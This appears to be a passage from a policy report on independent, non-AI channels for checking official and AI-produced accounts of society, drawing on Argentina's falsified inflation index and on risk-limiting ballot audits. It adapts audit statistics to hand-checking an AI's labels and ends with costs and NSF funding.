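*Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) describes what happened next. In February 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary for domestic trade, tried to obtain legally confidential price records. The government also pressed INDEC to count a product's controlled price even when shops had none in stock. In January 2007 Moreno's assistant, Beatriz Paglieri, arrived at INDEC to check the latest estimates. By February she had replaced Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in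 charge of the index. Monthly inflation fell from 1.1 per cent in January to 0.4 per cent in February, and INDEC announced changes in method that it never explained.

None of this stayed secret. INDEC's employees told the public what had happened and demonstrated every month. They had their wages cut in early 2008, and that May government supporters assaulted some of them. (The dismissal of the US labor statistics commissioner in 2025, by contrast, left career staff in charge of the numbers.)

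### Provincial offices, private economists and households

Argentina's provinces have their own statistics offices, which collect local prices using much the same methods as INDEC. The federal government pressed them to alter their indexes or stop publishing, and in September 2007 INDEC changed Mendoza's inflation rate before releasing it. San Luis, whose governor ran for president against Cristina Kirchner in 2007 and 2011, resisted longest. *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016* (Cavallo and Bertolotto, 2016) reports that San Luis's index had closely matched the national one before 2007. The table shows price rises over the year to December, with the San Luis figures rounded.

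| Year | INDEC | San Luis province |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 8.5% | 21% |
| 2008 | 7.2% | 21% |
| 2009 | 7.7% | 19% |
| 2010 | 10.9% | 27% |
| 2011 | 9.5% | 23% |
| 2012 | 10.8% | 23% |
| 2013 | 10.9% | 32% |
| 2014 | 23.9% | 39% |

The gap in these figures averages about 14 points a year. Cavallo and colleagues compared several unofficial indexes with INDEC's and estimated the gap at about 10 points.

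Gaps like these compound. If prices really rise at a rate a and the official index rises at a rate o, then after n years the true price level exceeds the official one by a factor of:

((1 + a)/(1 + o))ⁿ

If true inflation is 20 per cent and official inflation is 10 per cent, the ratio of the true price level to the official one is 1.09 after one year and 2.0 after eight. A worker whose pay followed the official index would then have lost half of their purchasing power. Even if true inflation were only 12 per cent, and no single figure looked alarming, the ratio would reach 1.16 after eight years and the worker would have lost 13 per cent.

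Private economists also collected prices. After losing her job, Bevacqua led a think tank, Buenos Aires City, that sampled prices in the capital using INDEC's old method. Torcuato Di Tella University had been asking households since August 2006 what inflation they expected over the next twelve months. Soon after the takeover, the typical answer moved away from the official rate and towards the unofficial ones.

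These sources were less independent than they look on a chart. For 2007, Bevacqua's index used data from Mendoza and from a private firm. The household survey measured beliefs, and people had been reading private estimates in the newspapers, so the survey's agreement with those estimates is fairly weak evidence that they were right.

### An index built from supermarket websites

The rival index that depended least on anyone in Argentina came from Inflación Verdadera ("True Inflation"), a website the economist Alberto Cavallo launched in March 2008. Cavallo (2013) explains in *Online and official price indexes* that a program visited the website of Argentina's largest supermarket chain every day. The program could find and store each price because the tags marking it in the page's code stayed the same when the price changed. It recorded about 11,560 prices a day between October 2007 and March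 2011.

Three steps turn those prices into an index. The first takes the n products in a category, such as milk, and finds the geometric average of their price changes since the day before:

R(t) = [(p₁,ₜ/p₁,ₜ₋₁) × (p₂,ₜ/p₂,ₜ₋₁) × … × (pₙ,ₜ/pₙ,ₜ₋₁)]^(1/n)

If one carton of milk goes up by 10 per cent and another stays the same, R is √1.10, a rise of 4.9 per cent. Multiplying the daily values together gives an index for the category:

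I(t) = R(1) × R(2) × … × R(t)

The last step averages the category indexes, using the official spending weight w of each category and the total W of those weights:

S(t) = Σ (wⱼ/W) × Iⱼ(t)

The program followed fixed instructions, and people made the important choices. The project's researchers explained on VoxEU, an economics website, that they picked large retailers that also sell in physical shops and mostly kept to products in the official baskets. Supermarket goods made up 48.5 per cent of Argentina's official index by weight. Rents, medical care and school fees were hard to find online, so the online index did not cover them directly.

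The same method gave roughly the official answer in four other countries. These are Cavallo's average annual inflation rates for supermarket goods:

| Country | Online prices | Official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Colombia | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Brazil | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| Venezuela | 27.4% | 29.4% |
| Argentina | 20.1% | 8.4% |

This comparison did the most to make the online index believable, because a general fault in online prices should have shown up in Chile too. The government's standing objection to private estimates was that their samples were small and unrepresentative, and Cavallo tested several versions of it. A second, more upmarket supermarket gave a similar result, and so did an index of the 597 products that had been under price controls. He also built an index from only the products whose prices had risen least within each narrow group, a selection possible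 only in hindsight, and its annual inflation was still often twice the official rate.

The table also shows that, in countries where nobody suspected the official index, online inflation differed from it by up to 2 points a year. Argentina's manipulation was easy to detect because it was larger, but a government that understated inflation by only 1 or 2 points a year would probably have passed the test, despite the damage such a gap does over time.

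However, official inflation rose and fell when online inflation did. When Cavallo built an index from one third of each day's online inflation, it closely resembled INDEC's. He suspects that the price collectors kept doing their jobs and a handful of people changed the totals at the end. If so, the original records were mostly sound, but outsiders could not use them to recalculate inflation.

The false index also distorted other statistics. INDEC put poverty at 9.9 per cent, but the rate was 25.9 per cent when calculated with Cavallo's prices. About one Argentine in six was poor by the country's own definition but missing from the official count.

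### Fines, Congress and the IMF

In February 2011 Moreno asked private consultants to hand over their methods, and most refused. The government fined some of them 500,000 pesos each, about $125,000 at the time. A judge rejected the fines in May, but in September the consultants received letters threatening prosecution if they kept publishing.

Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, got round this by collecting the private estimates and, from May 2011, publishing the average every month under their own names. Readers could no longer see which economist had produced which estimate and had to trust the politicians to average them correctly, but the estimates stayed in the newspapers. The provinces had no such protection because they depended on federal money, and Cavallo reports that seven announced they would stop publishing.

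The government could not fine people abroad for running a program that read public web pages. In February 2012 *The Economist* replaced the official figures with an index from PriceStats, a company that grew out of Cavallo's project.

The International Monetary Fund requires members to supply accurate data, but it did not find Argentina in breach until July 2011, more than four years after the takeover (IMF, 2016). On 1 February 2013 it issued a declaration of censure, the first against any member. In response, the economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, promised a new national index but said the Fund punished countries that ignored its prescriptions (MercoPress, *Argentina lashes back at the IMF but announces new CPI*, 2013).

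That index appeared in January 2014. At first it roughly agreed with the unofficial estimates, which is why the official inflation rate for 2014 is so much higher than for earlier years. Within a few months, it again showed lower inflation than they did. In April the government stopped publishing the poverty rate.

### Why exposure did not restore the index

By 2012 almost everyone who cared about Argentine inflation knew that the official figure was wrong, but this had little effect on INDEC. Cavallo guesses that the government had meant to hide what it thought was a temporary rise, then found the lie harder to admit each year. Nobody who objected could force the government to correct the figure. Argentina had repaid its IMF loans in 2006, so the Fund had little leverage over it, and Kirchner won re-election in 2011 with 54 per cent of the vote.

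The rival figures may even have made the false one easier to live with. In December 2012 Cavallo and colleagues ran an experiment with 3,138 people in an online poll. They told most of them that inflation was 10, 20 or 30 per cent according to either an official or an unofficial source, and then asked what they thought it was. (They did not have to lie, since so many measures were in circulation. INDEC's own figures for consumer prices, the prices used in calculating national output, and wages were rising by about 10, 20 and 30 per cent.) The researchers' model of how people learn from a doubtful source is a weighted average:

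new belief = (1 − w₁ − w₂) × old belief + w₁ × unofficial figure + w₂ × (official figure − expected bias)

Someone who expects the government to understate inflation by 10 points treats an official figure of 10 per cent as 20. Participants in the experiment behaved much like this, reacting to an official 10 per cent about as they did to an unofficial 20. They were far better educated than the average Argentine, but weighting the sample to match the population gave similar results.

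People who correct for errors in the official inflation figure can still set rents and wages sensibly. The government made the same correction when it raised the minimum wage by about 25 per cent in both 2011 and 2012. These corrections must have reduced the pressure to repair the index, although nobody has measured by how much. They also had a drawback, because households seem to have stopped believing good news about inflation. Between December 2012 and July 2013, households' inflation expectations rose by 1 point even though unofficial inflation fell by 5 points.

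Argentina began repairing its inflation index after Mauricio Macri, from the opposition, took office in December 2015. INDEC's new director suspended the existing index, and Bevacqua returned as technical director. She said a new index would take eight months, and she lost her job again in February 2016. The IMF lifted its censure in November 2016.

Argentina still has no reliable official inflation figures for the missing years. Cavallo and Bertolotto filled the gap with San Luis's index for most of 2007 and online prices after that, and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) uses San Luis's figures up to 2016. If the independent indexes had stopped once everyone knew the official figures were wrong, economists would have no usable series for those years.

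The courts took longer still, convicting Moreno in August 2024. According to Cholila Online (2025), he received a three-year suspended sentence and a six-year ban from public office for abuse of authority and for destroying or disabling public records. An appeals court upheld the sentence in May 2025. The conviction may not last, because the trial court must now consider whether too much time had passed to prosecute him, as Cappiello (2026) reports in *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena*.

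INDEC is in dispute again, over a milder matter. The government postponed an updated index early in 2026, and the institute's head, Marco Lavagna, left. In August, El Ancasti's *Trabajadores del INDEC cuestionan al Gobierno por frenar el nuevo cálculo* reported that INDEC staff had complained that the update had been blocked for 184 days. The cabinet chief calls the present index robust, according to Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026). National inflation in July was 2.1 per cent, well below the city of Buenos Aires' figure, as Jueguen (2026) notes in *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja y fue de 2,1%*. A one-month gap doesn't show that either index is wrong, because they cover different households and weight spending differently, but the city's index does give Argentines a second official figure to compare with INDEC's.

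### Independence from an interest

The case for non-AI channels has so far been mostly about independence from a technology, because a person who codes survey answers by hand will not repeat a model's mistakes. Argentina shows that independence from people with a stake in the results can matter more. San Luis and INDEC used nearly the same manual methods but answered to rival politicians, and their results were far apart. San Luis's results were close to Cavallo's, even though their methods were quite different, and neither answered to the federal government.

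The producers of the independent indexes might also have gained from reporting high inflation. San Luis's governor wanted Kirchner's job, Bevacqua had been fired, and PriceStats sells its data. However, exaggeration is unlikely because San Luis's index had matched INDEC's before 2007 and the online method matched official figures elsewhere.

The technology can still matter. Argentina is a test of deliberate falsification, and the rivals that exposed the false figures used several different methods. Honest offices that all relied on one language model could still miss the same thing, so a society needs some channels that don't share a model or an interest.

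An AI tool could track societal power independently, as Cavallo's program tracked prices, but only under certain conditions. The people who build and run it would need to have no stake in the answer, or at least a different stake from the people it reports on. That is easy to arrange for the price of milk, but every large supplier of models has a stake in whether AI companies are found to be gaining power. Buying from a competitor doesn't help much when both companies would rather the public stayed calm. The tool would also have to be out of reach of anyone it embarrassed. Argentina's government could reach a consultant in Buenos Aires but not a server abroad.

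The AI tool's evidence would also have to exist outside the tool. Anyone could compare a supermarket's shelf prices with those on its website, as Cavallo had done for a small sample of goods. Outsiders can't check Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude in this way because the conversations behind it are private. The tool's method would also have to stay the same from year to year, or its owners would have to rerun the old data after each update. Otherwise, a new version of the model could look like a change in society.

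The hardest condition to meet is finding a case like Chile, where people already know the right answer. Inflation has an agreed definition and dozens of countries measure it competently, but nobody publishes a trusted index of who holds power. Researchers could test a model on shifts that historians have documented, such as the decline of trade unions, but the historians' accounts will be in its training data. A fair test needs cases that aren't, and someone other than the model has to find out what happened in them.

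## Paper ballots and the hand audit of machine counts

In most American elections, voters mark a paper ballot and an optical scanner reads it. Nobody can watch the scanner's software count, but people can check the result afterwards by examining a random sample of the ballots. If a candidate won by ten points, a sample of a few hundred will usually show a clear lead. A sample will also usually show when the scanner gave the race to the wrong person.

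Each election therefore produces new records that no model has seen and that people can read correctly for themselves. Such records are hard to find when testing an AI tool's account of who holds power. Statisticians have worked out how few ballots people need to read to check a machine count, and much of their method also works for AI that classifies interviews, articles or court files.

### Software independence

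Rivest of MIT and Wack of the US standards agency NIST (2006) call a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed fault or alteration in its software "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". The software may have faults, as long as a wrong result leaves evidence that people can find. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test, because a recount would repeat the same numbers.

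Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, adds a stronger version of software independence, in which officials can also correct the result without holding the election again. Paper ballots make this possible because a hand count can replace the machine's. Rivest advises, "Verify the election results, not the voting system", because it is practically impossible to prove that complex software has no errors, which is at least as true of a language model.

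Rivest also considers having machines from two suppliers record every vote in parallel. He thinks this would be hard to arrange and unlikely to help, because both records would still depend on software. AI models also make correlated errors, which is a further reason to doubt that a second model can replace paper.

A non-AI channel in the weak sense is close to Rivest's stronger version, because people can use records made by humans to find and correct the AI's mistakes. A voting system meets Rivest's definition even if nobody ever checks the ballots, as long as somebody could. Rivest still thinks officials should always audit them.

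### Colorado's audit in November 2017

In a risk-limiting audit, people read randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. With a limit of 5 per cent, the audit would correct a wrong outcome at least 95 times in 100. The chance that a certified result is wrong is usually much lower than the risk limit, because most reported results are right before the audit.

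Colorado was the first state to complete such an audit statewide. *Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lovato, 2018), a guide from the US Election Assistance Commission, describes how it worked. Before the election, the secretary of state set a risk limit of 9 per cent for counties whose machines could show how they had read each ballot, and 20 per cent for the rest. County officials appointed checkers from both main parties. As staff scanned the ballots, they kept them in order and filled in a manifest that listed each batch, how many ballots it contained and which box held it.

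After the election, the secretary chose one contest in each county. The counties sent in their manifests, and those with suitable machines also sent their cast vote records, which show how the machine read each ballot. Then, on 17 November, members of the public rolled a ten-sided die 20 times, and a program used the resulting 20-digit number to pick the ballots that the checkers would read. This order matters because someone who knew the selection in advance could falsify the records of all the other ballots and still pass the audit.

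The checkers fetched each sampled ballot and entered the votes they saw. Fifty counties ran comparison audits, in which software compared these entries with the cast vote records. Six others used ballot polling, in which checkers just tallied the votes in the sample. If the evidence was too weak, the county had to draw more ballots. Fifty of the 56 counties finished in one round and six needed a second. According to the Colorado Secretary of State's *A new kind of election audit* (2017), the remaining eight counties either had no election or already counted by hand.

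*Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues, 2018) points out that the audit covered only contests within a single county, because the software could not yet combine counties. The audit also relied on the boxes holding all the valid ballots and no others, which officials have to establish separately in what the paper calls a compliance audit.

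Routine checks sometimes find a wrong result. *Risk-Limiting Audits (RLA)* (McBurnett and Branscomb, 2019) mentions a check in Palm Beach County, Florida, which revealed in 2012 that officials had certified the wrong outcome in two city council contests. Colorado has found nothing comparable. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA) FAQs* attributes most mismatches to checkers who fetched the wrong ballot or typed the wrong vote, and none so far to the voting system. In the 2022 audit, 186 of 233,223 votes (0.08 per cent) did not match, according to a summary on the Secretary of State's website.

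So the scanners seem to make fewer mistakes than the people who check them. The check is still worthwhile because faulty software could shift thousands of votes to the same candidate, while tired checkers make scattered mistakes.

### How many ballots people have to read

Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, introduced risk-limiting audits in 2007. According to *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022), the most widely tried method is a form of ballot polling called BRAVO. For a race with two candidates, let m be the reported margin as a fraction of the votes and a the risk limit. The checkers start with the number 1, multiply it by 1 + m for each ballot for the reported winner and by 1 − m for each ballot for the loser, and stop when the result reaches 1/a. If the reported winner actually tied or lost, the chance of ever reaching 1/a is at most a.

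For a margin of 10 points and a risk limit of 5 per cent, the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9 and the target is 20. A sample of 600 ballots with 330 for the winner and 270 for the loser gives 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, so the audit can stop. A split of 300 each would give about 0.05, and the checkers would have to continue.

When the reported margin is right, the logarithm of this number grows by about m²/2 per ballot. The typical sample is therefore:

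n ≈ 2 ln(1/a)/m²

A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots. One misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, so if the wrong candidate has a reported lead of m, the machine must have misread at least a fraction m/2 of the ballots. With a reported lead of 10 points, that is 5 per cent, and the chance that 60 random ballots all match is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent. Lovato gives 68 ballots for this case because the official method is slightly more cautious. The comparison figures below follow Lovato's, except for the middle two, which are scaled from them. The ballot-polling figures come from the formula.

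| Margin | Ballot polling, 5% risk limit | Comparison, 5% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 | 70 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 140 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 340 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 680 |

The sample-size formula does not include the number of votes cast, so 600 random ballots give as much information about a state as about a town, as long as they are a small part of the total. The margin matters much more, and halving it quadruples the sample needed for a ballot-polling audit. *Risk-Limiting Audits* (Shein and Brown, 2021) contrasts the newer method with many older audits, which ignored the margin and checked a fixed percentage of ballots whether the race was close or a landslide.

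Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026. One of the audited races was James Talarico's 12-point win over Ken Paxton, a margin of about 1.19 million votes (Radcliffe 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). At a risk limit of 5 per cent, ballot polling would typically require checking only about 420 of the nearly ten million ballots. The former television correspondent Lara Logan called the audit "worse than useless" because it covers a fraction of the votes, an objection that misunderstands the statistics. But she also wanted officials to investigate whether the voters were eligible, which they cannot determine by reading ballots.

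### Checking an AI's labels

Suppose a court releases 100,000 of an insurer's claim files, and researchers use AI to label each one according to whether an officer or a model made the decision. The file corresponds to the ballot and the label to the cast vote record. People can now read a random sample and compare their own labels with the AI's. If they read n files and find no errors, the highest error rate e consistent with that at the usual 95 per cent level satisfies:

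(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

If a check of 300 files finds no errors, e, the upper limit on the error rate, is about 1 per cent. One error raises it to about 1.6 per cent, and three raise it to about 2.6 per cent. A statistical office could run the same check on software that codes occupations.

Researchers often don't need the error rate itself, only assurance that errors have not changed the conclusion. If the AI's labels show that the model decided 60 per cent of claims, the conclusion that it decided most of them has a margin of 20 points, and the ballot-polling formula calls for checking about 150 files by hand. If the AI's figure is 51 per cent, the same conclusion requires checking 15,000.

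A slow trend is harder to confirm. To distinguish a share of 9 per cent one year from 10 per cent the next by reading alone, people would have to label about 6,600 random files from each year. They can reduce the work by using the AI's labels for the whole collection and correcting them with a smaller sample:

corrected share = AI's share in all files + (people's share in the sample − AI's share in the sample)

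Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general version of this method in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference. If the AI mislabels 2 per cent of files, with errors in both directions, a sample of about 1,500 files is enough. People need to draw a new sample every year, because an updated model may make different mistakes.

Lovato warns election officials against audit modules made by voting machine companies, because using them defeats the purpose of an independent check. An AI supplier's accuracy figures for its own system have the same weakness.

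### Rare records that matter most

A low overall error rate can hide a serious failure. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 files contain a note from a manager telling an officer not to overrule the model. These are probably the most informative files. The AI flags 250 of them, misses the other 250, and wrongly flags 50 ordinary files. That is 300 errors, a rate of 0.3 per cent. A random sample of 300 files will contain no errors about 40 per cent of the time. The researchers could then truthfully report an error rate below 1 per cent, even though the AI had missed half the notes.

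They would do better to divide the collection into groups and sample each one separately. They start by reading all 300 flagged files, which exposes the 50 false alarms. Next, they run an ordinary word search for "overrule" and similar terms on the unflagged files. Suppose it picks out 5,000, which contain 200 of the missed notes. A random 300 of these would turn up about 12. To estimate the total number missed, the researchers scale up the result from each group:

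missed notes = Σ Nₕ × kₕ/nₕ

Here Nₕ is the number of files in group h, nₕ the number that people read and kₕ the number of missed notes they found. For the word-search group, the estimate is 5,000 × 12/300 = 200, with a plausible range of about 100 to 350. That is enough to show that the AI is missing a large share of the notes. If the researchers also sampled 300 of the remaining files, they would read 900 files in total. A simple random sample of 900 files from the whole collection would find only about two missed notes.

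A sample of 300 from the remaining 94,700 files will probably contain no missed notes, but that would rule out only an error rate above 1 per cent, or about 950 files. Word searches and complaints from claimants can lead researchers to some of the unusual files, but putting a tight limit on the number of missed notes in the rest would require reading thousands of files.

### When people disagree about the right reading

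People nearly always agree on how to read a ballot, and election officials have rules for doubtful marks. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Conducting a risk-limiting audit*, checkers who cannot agree on what a voter intended must record their disagreement. These disagreements rarely matter unless a race is extremely close.

Social categories are more contentious. If a claims officer may overrule the model but must write a justification each time, people can reasonably disagree about whether the officer is the decision-maker. In the newspaper study by Russell and colleagues, two researchers sorted articles by topic and agreed on only 87 per cent of them. When people disagree that often, it makes little sense to claim that an AI's error rate is below 1 per cent.

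High agreement can also mean very little when a category is rare. If two people each give a label to a random 5 per cent of files, they will agree on 90.5 per cent of them by chance (0.05² + 0.95²). Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agree on 92 per cent of the files, κ is only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. They may need a clearer definition before they can check any AI.

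Sometimes people disagree about what power is, and no definition will settle the matter. Researchers can then publish the result under each definition. If the share of decisions that officers really control declines under both, the dispute matters less. If it declines under only one, the finding depends on the choice of definition, and more checking will not help.

### Missing records and bad questions

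People who audit ballots can't discover votes that were never cast, such as those of voters whom officials wrongly turned away. Rivest gives the related example of an electronic voter list with no paper copy. Even if every ballot is on paper, the software that records how many people voted may be wrong, and nobody can check it.

A paper record may also be wrong from the start. Some voters choose on a screen and a machine prints their ballot, but McBurnett and Branscomb note that many of these voters never check the printout. In a mock election that Matthew Bernhard and colleagues ran in Michigan, the machines changed one vote on every printed ballot, and only about 7 per cent of voters told a poll worker unprompted. An auditor would then be comparing the scanner's count with ballots that were already wrong. The same problem arises when an AI tool summarises an interview and the interviewee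 approves the summary without reading it.

Researchers can look for missing records by checking them against a separate list of what should exist, as election officials do when they compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted. Court case numbers usually run in sequence, so a gap may reveal a missing file. But these checks can't detect instructions that were never written down, such as a manager telling officers to stop overruling an AI model.

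Even an accurate count can misrepresent what voters wanted if the ballot is badly designed. In the 2000 presidential election, Palm Beach County used a "butterfly" ballot, with candidates' names on both sides of a single column of punch holes. Jonathan Wand and colleagues later estimated that it led more than 2,000 Democratic voters to choose Pat Buchanan by mistake. A hand recount would still have counted those votes for Buchanan. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

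Survey questions can fail in the same way. If an interviewer asks the claims officer only whether she uses AI at work, a person and a model will both code her answer correctly, but the answer won't show that an AI system now decides her cases.

### Errors that checkers share with the AI

An audit can also miss errors that the checkers share with the AI. Suppose an AI mislabels 6 per cent of the insurer's files, and the checkers make the same mistake in two-thirds of those, perhaps because both take "confirmed by officer" to mean that the officer decided. The audit will measure an error rate of 2 per cent. Reading more files will narrow the margin of error around that figure but won't bring it closer to 6 per cent.

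Colorado's checkers come from rival parties, which protects against a shared political interest. A team checking the insurer's files could similarly include people chosen by the union and by the company, though they might still share the assumptions of most office workers.

Checkers may also use AI. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model for a paid summarising task. A researcher who hires people online to check AI labels could end up comparing one model's labels with another's.

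Even honest and careful checkers can go wrong if they see the AI's answer first. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

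Labelling text seems to have the same problem. In 2025, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara had 410 people label texts for which the right answer was partly a matter of judgement. Those who saw a language model's suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade language models, the models scored higher. Trained coders might be less influenced than these online workers, though experience did not fully protect the radiologists.

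Deference weakens the limit that a clean sample puts on the error rate. Let q be the share of errors that checkers would have caught on their own but accept after seeing the AI's label. If they find no errors in n records, the limit becomes:

e ≈ 3/(n(1 − q))

With 300 records and q at 0.75, the AI's error rate could be as high as 4 per cent, not 1 per cent. If checkers approve whatever they see (q = 1), the audit sets no upper limit on that rate.

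Researchers can measure q by planting mistakes among the labels and counting how many the checkers accept. If the checkers accept 10 of 40 that they would otherwise have caught, q is 0.25. Real errors are likely to be subtler than planted ones, so the true value could be higher.

It is safer to hide the AI's label from the people checking it, as Colorado hides the machine's reading from its ballot checkers. McBurnett and Branscomb explain that the checkers enter what they see on the ballot without any feedback at the time. An early summary of 3,015 ballot sheets showed 20 possible mismatches. Officials had investigated four of them, and three seemed to be entry errors by the checkers.

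Checking blind is slower for a claim file than for a ballot, because the checker has to read the whole file instead of only the passage the AI relied on. The AI may also have detected something she missed. So she could record her own label first, then see the AI's and decide whether to change hers. If the researchers keep both of her answers, they can measure the AI's error rate against her first answer and count how often she switched to the AI's label.

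## What the channels cost and where their power to check ends

If a claim file takes 20 minutes to read, two people labeling all 900 files in the insurer example would need 300 hours each. At $60 an hour for pay and overheads, the check costs $36,000. Few checks on an AI-produced account are that cheap, and this one is possible only because a court had already released the files.

The table compares the seven cases. The costs are for the United States, except for the price index.

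| Channel | Original record | Where AI has entered | Cost | Delay | Who can interfere | What it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household job survey | Answers to an interviewer | Job coding in related surveys | About $150 an interview | 3 weeks | The government, through budgets, dismissals and shutdowns | A claim about large changes in employment |
| Opinion survey | A person's own answers | Answering, interviewing, simulated respondents | $25–2,000 an interview | Days to a year | AI agents, paid cheats, panel owners, funders | A claim about what most people think |
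| Newspaper reporting | Notes, recordings, documents | Research, quotations, drafting | $65,000 a year for a local reporter | A day to 8 months | Owners, business partners, sources | A named organisation's false statement |
| Court records | Sworn statements, internal documents | Complaints, police reports, some rulings | Up to $3 for most documents | Months to years | Parties who settle, judges who seal files | A company's account of one decision |
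| Ethnography | Field notes | Transcription, coding | $120,000–160,000 a site | About 20 months | Employers who refuse access | A claim that something never happens |
| Independent price index | Shop prices | None in Argentina, where a fixed program collected online prices | A few salaries (a guess) | A day to a month | Governments that can fine the producers | An official rate that is wrong by well over 2 points |
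| Ballot audit | Paper ballots | None | A few minutes of staff time per ballot | About 2 weeks | Officials who store the ballots | A wrong winner |

The cheap channels depend on money that others have already spent. A legal complaint costs $3 to download because the public pays for the courts, and a ballot audit is quick because the state has already printed, collected and stored the ballots.

A channel's price is a poor guide to what it can refute. An ethnography of one company costs about as much as 900 household interviews. The ethnography can disprove the assertion that claims officers always review the model's decisions, which no number of occupation codes could do, but it can't show how common unreviewed decisions are.

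### A yearly budget

The following budget would pay for a small permanent set of human channels in the United States if the government keeps paying for the household job survey, the courts and elections. It includes twice a local reporter's pay for each reporter, to cover editors, lawyers and travel as well.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face survey on influence at work and in politics | 2,000 interviews at $1,000 | $2,000,000 |
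| Quarterly telephone survey | 4,000 interviews at $100 | $400,000 |
| Workplace ethnographies | 10 sites at $140,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Reporters | 20 at $130,000 | $2,600,000 |
| Random sample of court complaints | 5,000 at $3, plus half an hour's reading each | $165,000 |
| Hand checks of AI-labelled collections | 20 at $36,000 | $720,000 |
| Storing the records and giving outsiders access | One-fifth of the above | $1,457,000 |
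| Total | | $8,742,000 |

The total is a little over 1 per cent of what the Bureau of Labor Statistics spends, or about 3 cents for each American adult.

The money doesn't buy very much. With 2,000 face-to-face interviews a year, a change between two years has to exceed about 3 percentage points to stand out from chance, and slightly more in practice because interviewers work in clusters of nearby homes. If the share of workers who feel they have influence fell by 1 point a year, it would take three or four years of surveys to detect the decline. Twenty reporters could not replace the local press. Putting one reporter in each of the 238 counties without local news would cost another $31 million.

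If the money ran short, collecting the records should come first, since the coding can wait until 2030 and the interviews can't.

### Paying for a backup

With only 3 cents at stake for each person, hardly anyone would notice gaining or losing these channels, so few people will lobby for them. An employer or agency that the channels embarrass has a much stronger reason to lobby against them. Similarly, Hamilton estimates that the *Washington Post* earned very little of the value its investigation created.

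A backup also looks wasteful until someone needs it. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a serious shift in power that the usual sources miss. The chance of ten years without one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. An official reviewing the programme after a decade would therefore probably find that it had caught nothing important, even if it had been worth the money.

Whether the programme is worth the money depends on the loss it could prevent. If the human channels catch half of the shifts that the usual sources miss, and people act on the warning one time in five, the programme has a 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent, chance of preventing a loss each year. It then pays for itself if the average loss prevented is above $8.7 million/0.002, or about $4.4 billion, which is roughly a seventieth of 1 per cent of annual US economic output. These probabilities are invented, and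 nobody has good ones, but the break-even point stays fairly low even if each is somewhat too high.

The safest channels are probably those that people also use for something else. The household survey has lasted because investors, employers and politicians want the unemployment rate every month, not because anyone regards it as insurance.

### The National Science Foundation's social science directorate

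The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by 54 per cent and eliminate its Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences. *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the request would keep the directorate's statistics centre as a separate programme with 41 per cent less money. Congress had rejected a similar overall cut a year earlier and given the agency $8.75 billion.

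The directorate provides nearly two-thirds of federal funding for basic academic research in these fields, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science* (2026). Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit* puts the share at 64 per cent of all US social science research, which seems to be the same figure with the words "federal" and "academic" left out.

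The NSF acted on the request without waiting for Congress. According to FABBS's *NSF Taking Steps to Diminish, if not Dismantle, SBE Directorate*, agency leaders told staff within hours of the request that the directorate would close by the end of the fiscal year, and the agency cancelled panels that were due to judge grant applications. FABBS represents scientific societies whose members depend on these grants, but later events fit its account.

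In August the NSF announced $1.5 billion in new funding opportunities, none of them for the directorate. A spokesperson told McMurray (2026, *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science*) that the directorate "has not been shut down", but a former programme director said the agency had frozen hiring and was not replacing colleagues whose terms were ending. Even if money arrived, the agency would have too few people to invite and assess applications quickly.

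Researchers and scientific societies sued the NSF on 9 November, arguing that its unilateral decision violates the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions (Spitalniak, 2026, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*). The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director since April 2025, and COSSA's *NSF Faces Another Leadership Shake-Up as Top Officials Prepare to Depart* (2026) reports that the acting director will retire at the end of the year.

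As of 1 December, Congress had not agreed on a budget, and the temporary law that funds the government was due to expire on 11 December. COSSA's *Issue 23 (December 1)* (2026) predicts another temporary law. It also says the Senate's draft bills reject the steep cuts and would keep science agencies' funding the same or raise it slightly.

That would not necessarily save the directorate. McMurray explains that Congress normally fixes only the NSF's total budget and sets out its other wishes in accompanying reports. So the agency could receive its full budget and spend none of it on the directorate, unless a court or the wording of the law prevents this.

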